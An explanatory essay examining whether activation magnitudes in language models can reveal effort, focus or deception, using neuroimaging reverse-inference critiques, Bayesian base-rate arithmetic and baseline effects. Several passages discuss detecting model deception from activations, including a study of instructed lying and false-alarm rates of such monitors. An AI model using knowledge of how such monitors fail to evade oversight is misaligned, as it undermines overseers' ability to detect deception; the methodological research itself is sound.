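# Reading effort, focus or deception from activation magnitude in language models

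## Activations, the ways of adding them up, and what is claimed from them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. To make each prediction, it computes internal numbers called activations, which anyone with a copy of the model can record. There are far too many to read one by one, so researchers often reduce them to a single figure, such as the number above some threshold or their overall size. If that figure is higher for one kind of input than another, people may say that the model tried harder, concentrated or was hiding something. Whether activation totals can support such descriptions is a question about measurement. A similar question arises in brain imaging, where researchers have long inferred mental processes from the amount of activity in a scan.

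Some of the works that draw this inference support it much better than others. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, use a theorem, correlations and interventions to argue that the length of a model's internal state vector signals its "reasoning intensity". Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, compared six small models on twelve kinds of prompt and assumed that activation magnitude "indicates processing intensity". In a student poster on lying, *Attribution Graph Analysis of Instructed Deception in Large Language Models*, Azmain (2026) counted about four times as many active components when the prompt asked for a wrong answer, and read this as a "massive new computational effort". An online forum post, *fMRI LIKE APPROACH TO AI ALIGNMENT / DECEPTIVE BEHAVIOUR*, takes the comparison with brain scans furthest,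 proposing to look for deception by letting neuron activation "play the role of energy consumption in fMRI".

### What the numbers are

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, or the hidden state. At any point in the stack, it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

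A layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention brings in information from other tokens, using weights that set how much each one contributes. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return to the original length. In most current models the nonlinear function is gated, meaning that one projection of the input multiplies another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. "Activation" can mean either the value of a neuron or an entry in the residual stream, so a total over neurons and a total over the residual stream are different measurements, even in the same layer.

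Single neurons seldom have one clear meaning, because many respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It approximates a hidden state h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a set much larger than the number of entries in h. The encoder computes f(h) = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and the decoder computes the approximation ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one "feature", and the matching entry f_i is its activation. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|f_i|. The first term penalises error in the approximation, and the second penalises the total activation, which pushes most activations to zero. People label features, for example as "negation", by looking at the text on which they are active, so the labels are interpretations. The researcher chooses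 λ and the number of features, and both affect how many features are active on a given token.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues use it to find what they call reasoning features. They generate one response with an explicit chain of thought and another that answers directly, average each feature's activation over the tokens of each response, and keep the features with the largest difference between the two averages.

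Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the brain-scanning method from which much of this vocabulary comes, measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of nerve cells. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic explains in *What Is Brain "Activation" on fMRI?* that firing cells use up oxygen and the blood supply more than compensates, producing the change that the scanner detects, called the BOLD signal. A region that looks more active might be sending more output, receiving more input, or doing more processing of its own. Neuroskeptic describes a 2010 experiment by Harris and colleagues that tried to separate the last two. They stimulated rats' whiskers and applied muscimol, a drug that reduces firing but leaves incoming signals alone, to the patch of cortex that handles whisker sensation. The oxygen response there fell by about 80%, which suggests that most of it came from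 processing inside the patch. Linking the signal to one kind of neural event in one part of a rat's brain required an experiment like this, and the experiment did not test whether the rat was trying.

### Ways of adding them up

Most of the totals in use belong to one of five types. Take a vector x with entries x₁, x₂ and so on.

- The **count above a threshold** is the number of entries whose absolute value exceeds some cut-off.
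- The **sum of absolute values** is Σ|x_i|, also called the L1 norm.
- The **L2 norm** is √(Σx_i²), the ordinary length of the vector.
- The **share of squared size in the largest entries** is the sum of the k largest squares divided by the sum of all of them. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) calls a measure of this sort Top-k Energy, and uses it to gauge how sparse the last hidden state is.
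- The **number of active SAE features** is a count taken after an SAE has rewritten the vector.

One might expect these to rise and fall together. Two vectors of four entries are enough to show that they need not.

| Measure | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Count above 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3 | 4 |
| L2 norm | 3 | 2 |
| Share of squared size in the largest entry | 1 | 0.25 |

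The second vector is more active by the count and the absolute sum, but the first is more active by the L2 norm, because squaring gives extra weight to large entries. The square of 3 is 9, while the squares of four ones add up to only 4. The ranking by count also depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2 changes the counts from 1 and 4 to 1 and 0, which reverses the order. Doubling every entry doubles the absolute sum and the L2 norm, does not change the share in the largest entry, and may change the count.

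The number of active SAE features also depends on which directions the SAE has available. Suppose its only features point along the four axes. Representing (1, 1, 1, 1) then takes four features. If the SAE also has a feature in the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), that feature alone reproduces the vector exactly at strength 2. The count falls from four to one, although the hidden state has not changed. Of the five measures, only the L2 norm stays the same however the axes are rotated. This is an advantage in the residual stream, where a single coordinate need not mean anything by itself.

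A quantity called magnitude may not measure magnitude. The "final activation" of Moghadasi and Ghaderi is the plain average of the signed entries in the last layer, so the vector (3, −3, 0, 0) would score zero. Their averages by model run from −1.836 for BLOOM-560M to 0.328 for GPT-2, and they describe the 0.0009 of another model, Phi-1, as remarkably low activation intensity. Large positive and large negative entries can also average to nearly zero, so the figure does not show whether intensity is low or high. Their sparsity measure is the share of entries with an absolute value below 0.01, taken in whichever layer that share is highest. Because the cut-off is the same for every model, a model whose activations were all ten times smaller would look sparser even if the pattern was identical.

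### Difficulty, effort, focus and amount of computation

Effort, focus and deception need to be defined as carefully as the activation totals they are inferred from. Psychologists have long distinguished effort from difficulty in people, and the basic distinction is fairly settled. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, define effort as the intensification of mental or physical activity in the service of a goal. Effort mediates between how well someone could do and how well they actually do, so a person who is able to do algebra may still fail easy problems for lack of effort. Difficulty is a property of the task, especially how error-prone it is. People usually work harder on harder tasks, but Inzlicht and colleagues note that this stops being true when the incentives are too low or the demands too high. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort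 experienced as costly?*, give a perceptual example: a visually degraded picture can be hard to make out without being effortful, because trying harder will not supply detail that is missing from the image.

Effort in this sense is something a person allocates and could have withheld. *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017) treats effort the same way. It reviews how people weigh the benefits of cognitive control against its drawbacks, and why they sometimes appear not to exert the effort a task requires.

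To study effort separately, an experimenter has to vary it while holding the task fixed, which is awkward. Fleming, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Measuring cognitive effort without difficulty*, point out that the usual laboratory tasks raise effort and difficulty together. In the N-back task, for instance, people compare each item with the one N places earlier, so a larger N feels more effortful and also leaves more to remember and get wrong. Fleming and colleagues instead ask people to classify the digits one to nine as odd or even, and change only the order of the digits. The least demanding sequences switch between odd and even once or twice, and the most demanding switch seven or eight times. Each participant also gets a time limit based on their own speed on the most demanding sequences, which should keep success rates comparable.

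A more direct approach is to ask people to vary their effort. In *Understanding mechanisms of voluntary engagement of mental effort using active inference* (Maramotti, Parr and colleagues, 2026), twenty volunteers did the Stroop task, naming the colour of the letters in a word such as RED printed in green. They were told to work "with maximum exertion" in some runs and "as relaxed as possible" in others. The stimuli were of the same kind throughout, so the instruction varied effort separately from the demands of the task.

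Language-model studies rarely have a comparison like this. *HyperLens* (2026) proposes a measure of "cognitive effort" based on how a model's confidence develops through its layers, and reports that it is higher on hard tasks than on easy ones in almost every case. But a measure that tracked only difficulty would give the same result. Separating effort from difficulty would require a task of constant difficulty on which the model does varying amounts of optional processing.

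Maramotti and colleagues distinguish three senses of mental effort: the resources a task recruits automatically, the engagement a person adds voluntarily, and the feeling of strain. In the first sense, a model could show effort even if it could not withhold any. Psychologists have an established history of using the term this way, and researchers can reasonably keep doing so. But "the model is working hard" then means little more than "this input makes the model process differently", and it no longer suggests that the model is trying, which is what makes the phrase interesting. Even for people, Otto and colleagues still list an agreed operational definition of mental effort among the field's open questions.

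*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* avoids the problem by calling what it studies difficulty. It varies four kinds of difficulty: the depth of reasoning, the number of plausible wrong options, conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training, and the length of the context. These make different demands on a model, so there is no reason to assume that one activation total responds to all four in the same way.

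Focus is easier to confuse with a property of the numbers, because a sparse vector is literally concentrated. The vector (3, 0, 0, 0) is as concentrated as a vector can be, whether its one large entry relates to the question or to an irrelevant remark earlier in the prompt. Focus means concentration on what matters for the task, so showing that a model is focused requires an independent account of what matters. *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (2025) skips this step. It proposes reading a model's attention weights as a proxy for its "cognitive state", and counts highly attended material as relevant and the rest as extraneous.

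Attention figures can also mislead when they depend on prompt length. Moghadasi and Ghaderi report an attention entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, of about 196 for mathematical prompts and 47 for scientific explanations, and suggest that the lower figure reflects more focused attention. The entropy of attention from one token over a 20-token prompt cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. The reported values are much larger because the formula adds up the entropies of all the positions in the prompt. Longer prompts therefore tend to score higher whatever their subject, and the sample mathematical prompts include a word problem about a train, while the scientific ones include the shorter "Explain photosynthesis".

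Amount of computation can mean the number of operations the hardware executes or how much of the network's activity the output depended on, and the two can differ in language models. *Sparse or Dense?* (2026) estimates the second by treating the model as a graph of connections and estimating how many must be kept, for a given input, to reproduce the full model's output within a set error. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) does this for ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The density it measures tends to be higher when the model's prediction is more uncertain, and it rises for rarer words. In this second sense, some inputs use measurably more of a model than others. This density differs from all five totals above, so a researcher who wants to use a norm as a stand-in for it would have to show that the two agree.

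### What a token costs

The operations the hardware executes hardly vary with the activations. Most of the work in a transformer, the standard design for language models, is multiplying vectors by matrices of fixed size. Multiplying (3, 0, 0, 0) by a four-by-four matrix takes 16 multiplications, and so does multiplying (1, 1, 1, 1), because an ordinary routine doesn't skip zeros. In a model of realistic size, a matrix that turns a residual stream of 4,096 entries into 14,336 neurons holds about 59 million weights, and the chip performs about 59 million multiplications with it for every token, easy or hard. The work in attention grows with the number of earlier tokens, but their activation values don't affect it.

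Most mixture-of-experts models also use the same amount of arithmetic for every token. They split the feed-forward block into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network chooses a few experts for each token based on its activations. The number chosen is usually fixed, for example at two out of eight. In variants where the number changes from token to token, the routing decision would be a better record of the computation used than any norm.

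In the poster about lying, Azmain used a careful design, comparing prompts that differ in exactly one token, "correctly" or "incorrectly". The two prompts are therefore equally long, and the model, a dense one with about 4 billion parameters, did the same number of multiplications on both. The fourfold difference in active components may well reflect something about how the model handles the instruction, but it cannot mean that the model did more computation.

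Brain activity is physically linked to energy use, which is part of the analogy's appeal. Otto and colleagues put the brain at about 2% of body mass and 20% of the body's energy use. Around 80% of the brain's share maintains its baseline state, and the other 20%, or some 4% of the body's total, varies with cognitive demand. How much extra energy effortful thinking uses is disputed. According to *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort*, blood glucose measured outside the brain stays stable during mental work, which suggests little extra energy use, but animal studies find glucose depleted in particular brain regions, and human scans regularly show local rises in metabolic activity. Even on the sceptical reading, a nerve cell uses more energy when it fires more, whereas a neuron in a dense transformer requires the same multiplications whether its activation is 0 or 3.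 The forum proposal to treat activation as a stand-in for energy consumption therefore relies on a link between activity and energy use that fMRI has and the model lacks.

Activation totals can still be informative, since the entries of a hidden state carry some information about what a model is doing. But the model does the same amount of arithmetic whether those entries are large or small, so a larger total does not by itself mean that the model did more work.

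There are exceptions. A model does more total computation when it writes a longer answer, because it processes more tokens. Early-exit systems stop at an intermediate layer once the prediction there looks confident enough. Other systems skip neurons that are likely to be inactive. *SelectInfer* (2026) describes one called CoreInfer, which identifies the active neurons while it processes the prompt and skips the computation for the rest. In such systems, the number of active neurons does track the computation performed. Zhang and colleagues use the L2 norm to guide extra passes through chosen layers, so their method links the norm to computation by design.

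The last exception is electrical power, which varies even when the number of operations does not. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, 2022) ran the same algorithm on an NVIDIA A100 chip with matrices of the same size and found that power differed by up to 67% depending on the values in them. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (*Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, 2024) studied which properties of the values matter by multiplying 2,048 by 2,048 matrices on the same type of chip. Running times agreed to within microseconds for each number format, while power varied by up to 38%.

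The pattern gives little support for inferring effort from the size of activations. When Gregersen and colleagues drew values around zero and widened their spread, which raises the L2 norm in proportion, power draw did not change significantly. Raising the average value could lower power draw in the floating-point formats. Adding zeros generally lowered it too, although in matrices already sorted by size it first rose, peaking at 30 to 40% zeros. They hypothesise that power draw follows the number of bits that flip inside the chip from one operation to the next, which would depend more on how similar neighbouring values are in binary form than on how large they are. The matrices were synthetic, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a running language model.

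## Inferring a mental process from activity: the argument from probability

A dense model does the same arithmetic whatever its activations are, so inferring effort from an activation total relies on an association. High totals have accompanied demanding prompts in the past, so a researcher who sees a high total on a new prompt concludes that the model is working hard. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. In an ordinary brain-imaging experiment, the experimenter instead starts with a task that should involve some mental process and looks for the areas that become active.

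*Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) became the standard critique of such inferences. One of its examples concerns the amount of activity, not just its presence. Researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward, when the animals suckled pups than when they received cocaine. They concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

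The argument has three steps. Area Z was active during this task. In earlier studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using process X. Therefore people used process X in this task. This is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Area Z could have been active for another reason, just as a street can be wet when it hasn't rained. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only when process X occurred, but few brain areas are that selective. Poldrack still sees value in the inference. Scientists often reason from an observation to whatever would explain it, and he thinks this can lead to real discoveries. He asks how much evidence the activity provides.

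### The inference in Bayes' theorem

Write M for the mental process and A for the activity. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the process once someone has observed the activity:

P(M | A) = P(A | M) P(M) / [P(A | M) P(M) + P(A | not M) P(not M)]

P(M) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan. It depends on the task; for example, a reading task makes language processing likely. P(A | M) is how often the activity appears when the process occurs, and P(A | not M) is how often it appears otherwise. The ratio of P(A | M) to P(A | not M), called the Bayes factor, measures how selective the activity is for the process. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. By a convention going back to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

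The denominator equals P(A), the overall rate of the activity, and *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) gives the theorem in that shorter form. Since P(A | M) cannot exceed 1, the posterior cannot exceed P(M) / P(A), so activity that is common everywhere can never be strong evidence for any particular mental process.

A 2011 newspaper article illustrates this limit. Its writer had scanned sixteen people while they heard or saw a ringing iPhone, found activity in the insula, and concluded that they loved their phones. In *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack reproduces the reply he sent with 44 other neuroscientists, which pointed out that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making its activity is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones. At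 a base rate of one third, insula activity can at most triple the probability of love, even if love always activates the insula.

### Broca's area as a test

Poldrack quantified a more plausible inference, from activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, to language processing. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activations within a cube 20 mm wide centred on a point in this region.

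| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19% of language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8.5% of others (199 of 2,353), which gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If the prior probability of language processing is 0.5, activity in the area raises it to 0.69. This is weak evidence by Jeffreys's convention, even though the link between this area and language is one of the best known between a brain region and a mental function.

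A prior of 0.5 may also be too high. Researchers usually resort to reverse inference for processes that their task did not directly manipulate, so a lower prior is more appropriate. Language comparisons made up 27% of the database, and using that as the prior gives a posterior of 45%. The absence of activity is even less informative, because 81% of the language comparisons reported no activity in this area.

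Poldrack is open about the weaknesses of the estimate. The database covered only part of the literature, and he leaves open how the choice of entries might bias the result. The labels were also coarse. BrainMap filed cognitive studies under headings such as attention, language, memory, music and reasoning, which are much broader than the processes that psychologists have theories about. (Effort was not among the headings for cognition.)

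### The same calculation for a language model

Suppose that a model is in a state of high effort on half of the prompts in some collection, and that its hidden states have a high norm on 80% of those prompts. That sounds like a good indicator. But if the norm is also high on 60% of the other prompts, the probability of high effort given a high norm is

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57,

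which is hardly better than the 0.5 we started with. If the norm is high on only 10% of the other prompts, the probability is 0.89. The 80% is the same in both cases. Everything depends on the second figure, and on the prior.

| Prior probability | Norm high in 60% of other cases | Norm high in 10% of other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.008 |

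The bottom row matters most for deception. If a model lies on one prompt in a thousand, more than 99% of alarms are false, even with the more selective signal.

An experiment that finds higher norms on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones estimates how likely a high norm is when the model is making more effort. It estimates how likely a high norm is without that effort only for easy mathematics, which is one reason the choice of comparison condition matters. Rare words, long prompts or odd formatting might also raise the norm without any extra effort, and the estimate leaves these cases out. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe the same problem with reaction times. Attributing slower responses to memory load seems safe only because of background assumptions about the task. People respond more slowly when they have more items to remember, but they also respond more slowly to smaller pictures,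 and few psychologists would say that small pictures burden memory.

The definition of "high" also limits how much a high norm can raise the probability of effort. If a researcher calls a norm high when it is above the median, half of all norms are high by definition, so a high norm can at most double the prior probability. A stricter cut-off raises this ceiling but misses more effortful prompts.

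Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent signs with a Bayes factor of 1.33 each, as in the 60% case, would together give a factor of about 18. But norms from ten neighbouring layers of the residual stream are not independent, so multiplying their Bayes factors would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Does a larger region always make a weaker sign?

Poldrack repeated his Broca's area calculation with cubes of four sizes centred on the same point. The Bayes factor fell from 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide to 2.4 at 12 mm, 2.3 at 20 mm and 1.7 at 40 mm. The anatomical region that researchers often equate with Broca's area has roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube, so he suspects that region size alone gives many common reverse inferences low selectivity. Activation totalled over a whole language model covers the largest possible region, so it probably has the lowest selectivity.

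The analogy is only partly right, because the two measurements combine their parts differently. The database search counted a comparison as active if it reported activation anywhere in the cube. Enlarging the cube brings in activations from unrelated tasks. A cube as large as the brain would be active in nearly every comparison, whether or not the comparison involved language, and the Bayes factor would approach 1. A sum does not saturate in this way, and adding units can make it more selective.

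Suppose a model has 10,000 units whose values vary independently from prompt to prompt, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 100 (the square root of 10,000). If high effort raises every unit by 0.05, any single unit is almost useless as a sign of effort, but the sum rises by 500, or five standard deviations, and separates the two states very well. If high effort instead raises just 100 of the units, by 1 each, the sum rises by only one standard deviation. The sum would then exceed a cut-off halfway between the two averages on 69% of high-effort prompts and 31% of others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.2, about the same as for Broca's area. A sum over only the 100 relevant units would rise by ten of its own standard deviations, and the two states would almost never overlap.

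So a total is suited to detecting a process that affects the whole network slightly, but it loses most of the evidence about a process that affects a few units a lot. The calculation also assumes that units vary independently, which is unlikely. In the first case, suppose that prompt length also moves all 10,000 units up and down together, with a standard deviation of 0.05 each. This adds variation with a standard deviation of 500 to the total, as large as the effect of effort, and reduces the separation from five standard deviations to about one. Adding more units does not help, because the shared variation grows as fast as the effect of effort.

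Poldrack's result is therefore a reason to check whether a smaller set of units is more selective than the whole-network total, but it does not show that whole-network totals must be unselective. Researchers can run this check on any model whose activations they can record.

### What the replies rescue

Several researchers thought Poldrack's critique had made people too pessimistic about reverse inference. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, a brain-imaging study that relies on reverse inference, accepts that such inferences sometimes fail. Many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate, a region near the front of the brain's midline, as a sign of conflict between possible responses, before researchers found that physical or mental effort raises activity there even without conflict. The study still calls rejecting every reverse inference on such grounds overly pessimistic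 and unwarranted. The replies to Poldrack differ in which uses of reverse inference they defend, and some are more useful than others to someone who has only a single activation total.

Kalina Christoff and Adrian Owen replied in 2006 that Poldrack had sorted studies by domain, such as language or memory, whereas some frontal regions might respond to the complexity of a task in any domain. Such a region would look unselective when studies are sorted by domain, but much more selective if they were sorted by complexity. This reply is the most helpful one for activation totals, because nobody expects a norm to distinguish language from music, but it might well rise with complexity. If it does, the total should be higher for more complex prompts within arithmetic, within programming and within grammar, and a complex prompt in one domain should score higher than a simple one in another. Passing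 this test would make the total a sign of difficulty, but would not yet show that it is a sign of effort.

**Comparing two hypotheses.** The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed in 2014 that reverse inference should be comparative. *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision* (McCaffrey and Machery, 2016) summarises the idea as comparing how likely the activity is under one process with how likely it is under a specific rival, rather than under everything else. This comparison shows which of the two the evidence favours without needing a prior. It also works for a single total, such as an activation norm, provided that someone names the rival. If a norm is high on 80% of effortful prompts, 20% of routine ones and 80% of prompts full of rare words, a high norm favours effort over routine processing by four to one but does not favour effort over rare words. The conclusion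 is sound but narrow, and someone summarising it could easily turn "the norm favours effort over routine processing" into "the norm shows effort".

**Forward inference.** *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006) suggests using brain activity to choose between theories without first knowing what any region does. Suppose one theory implies that two tasks use the same processes, and another implies that the tasks differ in at least one process. Qualitatively different patterns of activity in the two tasks would support the second theory. The argument assumes only that the same process does not move from one region to another within an experiment.

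In Henson's example, eleven volunteers saw words and said whether they remembered studying each one or just knew that it was familiar. A region at the back of the brain was more active for remembered words, and one in the right frontal lobe was more active for known words. A theory with a single scale of memory strength predicts that the two responses differ only in the amount of the same activity, so the opposite changes in the two regions seemed to count against it. But in a second experiment, the frontal region was most active when people had low confidence in their answer, whether they called the word old or new, so its activity probably reflected checking rather than memory strength. Henson uses this to show that forward inferences depend on which theories are under consideration.

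By a "qualitative" difference, Henson means more than different amounts of activity. At a minimum, the effect of the task has to differ between regions, and both regions have to change in the same direction from a baseline in at least one of the tasks. A single total can't show such a difference. Suppose a model's norms at two layers are 10 and 10 on some baseline text, 14 and 12 on factual questions, and 12 and 14 on logic puzzles. The reversal between the layers would be evidence of different processing, but the sum is 26 for both tasks. Norms of 12 and 12 on easy puzzles and 14 and 14 on hard ones would give different totals, but would fit a single process running more or less strongly. Forward inference is about whether processes differ, while effort is usually a claim about how much of a process there is, so forward inference would be poorly suited to studying effort even with better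 data.

Critics often object that one condition was simply "more difficult" than another. Henson thinks this objection has little force unless they say how to vary difficulty while holding the process of interest constant, because that process may be what makes the task slow or error-prone. The same applies to anyone who dismisses an activation norm as "just difficulty" without proposing an experiment that would separate difficulty from the process of interest.

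Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, extends Henson's method to any number of theories by applying Bayes' theorem to them. A theory's probability then depends on how well it and its competitors predict the results. Heit reviews four studies that compared deductive with inductive reasoning, three of which used identical materials and changed only the question. All four found somewhat different patterns of activity, which he takes as a good case for theories with two kinds of reasoning process. He also warns that patterns can differ for reasons unrelated to the kind of reasoning, such as how often people answer "yes". To apply the method to an activation norm, the list of theories would have to include prompt length and word frequency alongside effort. A norm that is equally likely under all of them would not change their relative probabilities.

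**Large-scale decoding.** Poldrack's own answer, proposed in 2011, was to replace informal reverse inference with statistical prediction. Researchers train a classifier on scans with known labels, then measure how often it labels new ones correctly. Poldrack's slides describe Neurosynth, a tool for doing this on a large scale. It extracts activation coordinates from tables in published papers (5,809 papers at the time) and links them to terms in the text. A classifier can then estimate which of two or more terms best fits a new activity map.

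Decoding still depends on good labels. In 2015, an analysis of the Neurosynth database was used to claim that the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for pain. Papers that used words like "painful" reported activity there more consistently than papers that did not, while the same was not true of a list of control-related words that included "effort". According to *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, critics reanalysed the database after identifying each study's topic by hand from its title and abstract. With these new labels, the region no longer appeared selective for pain, as activity there implied a 12% probability that the study was about pain, compared with 19% for attention and 12% for memory.

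In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) worked from the original images instead of published coordinates. They combined 30 studies with 837 participants, 196 experimental conditions and almost 7,000 activation maps, and described each condition with terms from a shared vocabulary. They tested their decoder by repeatedly holding out three whole studies and predicting their terms. It could identify components of tasks that it had not been trained on, which is about the strongest evidence for reverse inference in the field. But the terms were mostly concrete, such as faces, digits, left hand and calculation. The studies overlapped so little in higher-level cognition that "language" was the only such term the researchers added. According to *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of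 human cognition*, there is a related trade-off, because the most accurate decoders choose among a few known states and there is little evidence that they generalize to new laboratories, designs and populations.

A decoder whose only input is one total is a cut-off with a measured error rate. This is better than guessing, but decoders succeed mostly by using patterns across many locations. The vectors (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0) have the same count, absolute sum, L2 norm and concentration, so no cut-off on those totals can tell them apart, but a classifier that takes all four entries as input easily can. AI researchers often train such classifiers on hidden states, although a classifier's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

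### What is different about a model

Much of the problem Poldrack describes comes from the limits of brain scanning. Poldrack and Yarkoni argue that mental states can in principle be inferred from brain states, but that a single study can't compare enough conditions to show that a pattern is specific to one of them. They think narrower claims may be feasible, for instance that when a person is reading, a certain pattern implies that they are processing spelling.

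These limits are much looser for a language model. A researcher can record every unit exactly, rather than through an indirect signal like blood oxygen, and can run the same model on millions of prompts. With a random sample of one million, the sampling error on a rate of 60% is about 0.05 percentage points. The researcher can also include hundreds of kinds of prompt in the "other cases", and can easily examine narrower claims about what a high norm implies when the prompt is, for example, an algebra problem.

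Even a precise estimate of how often the norm is high on prompts that don't require high effort depends on which prompts are sampled. Suppose the norm is high on 10% of casual chats and 70% of legal documents, none of which requires high effort. The overall rate is 40% if the sample is half chat and half legal, and 64% if it is nine-tenths legal. If the norm is high on 80% of prompts that do require high effort, and the prior probability of high effort is 0.5, the probability of high effort given a high norm is 0.67 with the first sample and 0.56 with the second, although the model is the same. A threshold calibrated on one company's traffic may therefore not work on another's.

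The larger obstacle is labeling the prompts. The 80% in the worked example was invented, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it, because that requires a set of prompts on which the model is known to be exerting effort, identified by something other than the norm. Researchers could calibrate the norm against error rates, the length of written reasoning or the time people need for the same problems. This is legitimate and may be useful, but the norm would then indicate likely error, long answers or slow human work rather than effort. Telling the model to try hard, as experimenters do with people, changes the text of the prompt, which changes the activations whether or not the model exerts more effort. Brain imaging at least starts with labels such as "this person was reading", and its subjects can report strain.

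McCaffrey and Machery object to a proposal in psychology to revise the list of mental processes based on patterns in brain data. They call this reification, meaning that it treats the abstract products of a statistical technique as real psychological entities. A similar approach for language models would get the label from the activations, by finding the main direction in which they vary across prompts and calling it effort.

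### Lessons for AI interpretability

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that interpretability researchers are repeating debates that neuroscience has already had. They cite Poldrack's paper as evidence of how hard it is to infer function from recordings. They are also wary of assuming that enough data will solve the problem. Large projects to map all the brain's connections were supposed to help explain cognition, but critics say that they "overpromised and underdelivered", partly because circuits rarely match functions one to one. Complete access to a model's activations is an advantage, but it might disappoint in the same way.

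Vilas and colleagues recommend explaining a model at four levels: what it computes and why, the algorithm, the basic operations that carry out the algorithm, and the parts of the network that implement those operations. Their running example is factual recall, which they define as completing a triple such as (France, capital, ?) with an answer from a given set of facts. An activation total belongs to the lowest level. Claims about effort usually don't cover the other three, because nobody has specified what a model computes when it tries harder or which steps would change.

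Vilas and colleagues' advice on testing is closer to Poldrack's arithmetic. They want severe tests, which would very probably expose a hypothesis if it were false, and they tell researchers to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent. For a norm, this means measuring how often it is high without effort. They also say that a hypothesis should predict something different from what one would expect of an untrained model, and that researchers should compare it with other plausible mechanisms. If a network with random weights also produced larger norms on hard prompts, the difference could hardly reflect a learned capacity to try harder.

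The position paper *An Inner Interpretability Framework* also suggests checking methods on systems whose design is already known. An early-exit model would be a natural candidate, since the number of layers it runs on each token is recorded, and a researcher could check whether the norm predicts it. The paper doesn't report such a test. A good result would validate the norm only as a measure of computation in that kind of system, but it would be one of the few cases where both probabilities in the Bayes factor were estimated using a known answer.

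## The choice of baseline

A claim that a norm is high on 80% of effortful prompts depends on what counts as high. Activity is high or low only relative to a baseline, and a different baseline can reverse the result. Brain-imaging researchers include this comparison in their definition of "activation". In *Task-evoked metabolic demands of the posteromedial default mode network*, the word meant a rise relative to a baseline. When people played the video game Tetris in a scanner, the baseline was looking at a cross on a screen. In another condition, people had their eyes open and the baseline was having them closed, so open eyes were part of the baseline in the first comparison but the condition being studied in the second.

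### Rest is not zero

Rest can be a misleading baseline for measuring brain activity. In *When zero is not zero* (2001), Craig Stark and Larry Squire used fMRI to study the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that people need for forming new memories. They measured its activity during memory tasks, during rest and during several undemanding tasks that could serve as alternative baselines, such as judging whether a digit was odd or even. The region was substantially more active during rest than during the undemanding tasks. Using rest as the baseline therefore reduced or eliminated the apparent activity from the memory tasks, or even made it negative.

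Stark and Squire concluded that a good deal of cognitive activity goes on during rest. They found that the medial temporal lobe was less active when people judged whether digits were odd or even than when they had nothing to do. This is a problem for anyone who reads effort from activity, because Fleming and colleagues use odd-or-even judgements to vary mental effort.

Hospitals that map a patient's language areas face the same problem. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* calls rest an "uncontrolled state" and shows how the map for a word-meaning task changes when the control is judging tones instead of resting. People use language in their heads while they rest, so subtracting resting activity can hide some of the areas doctors want to find.

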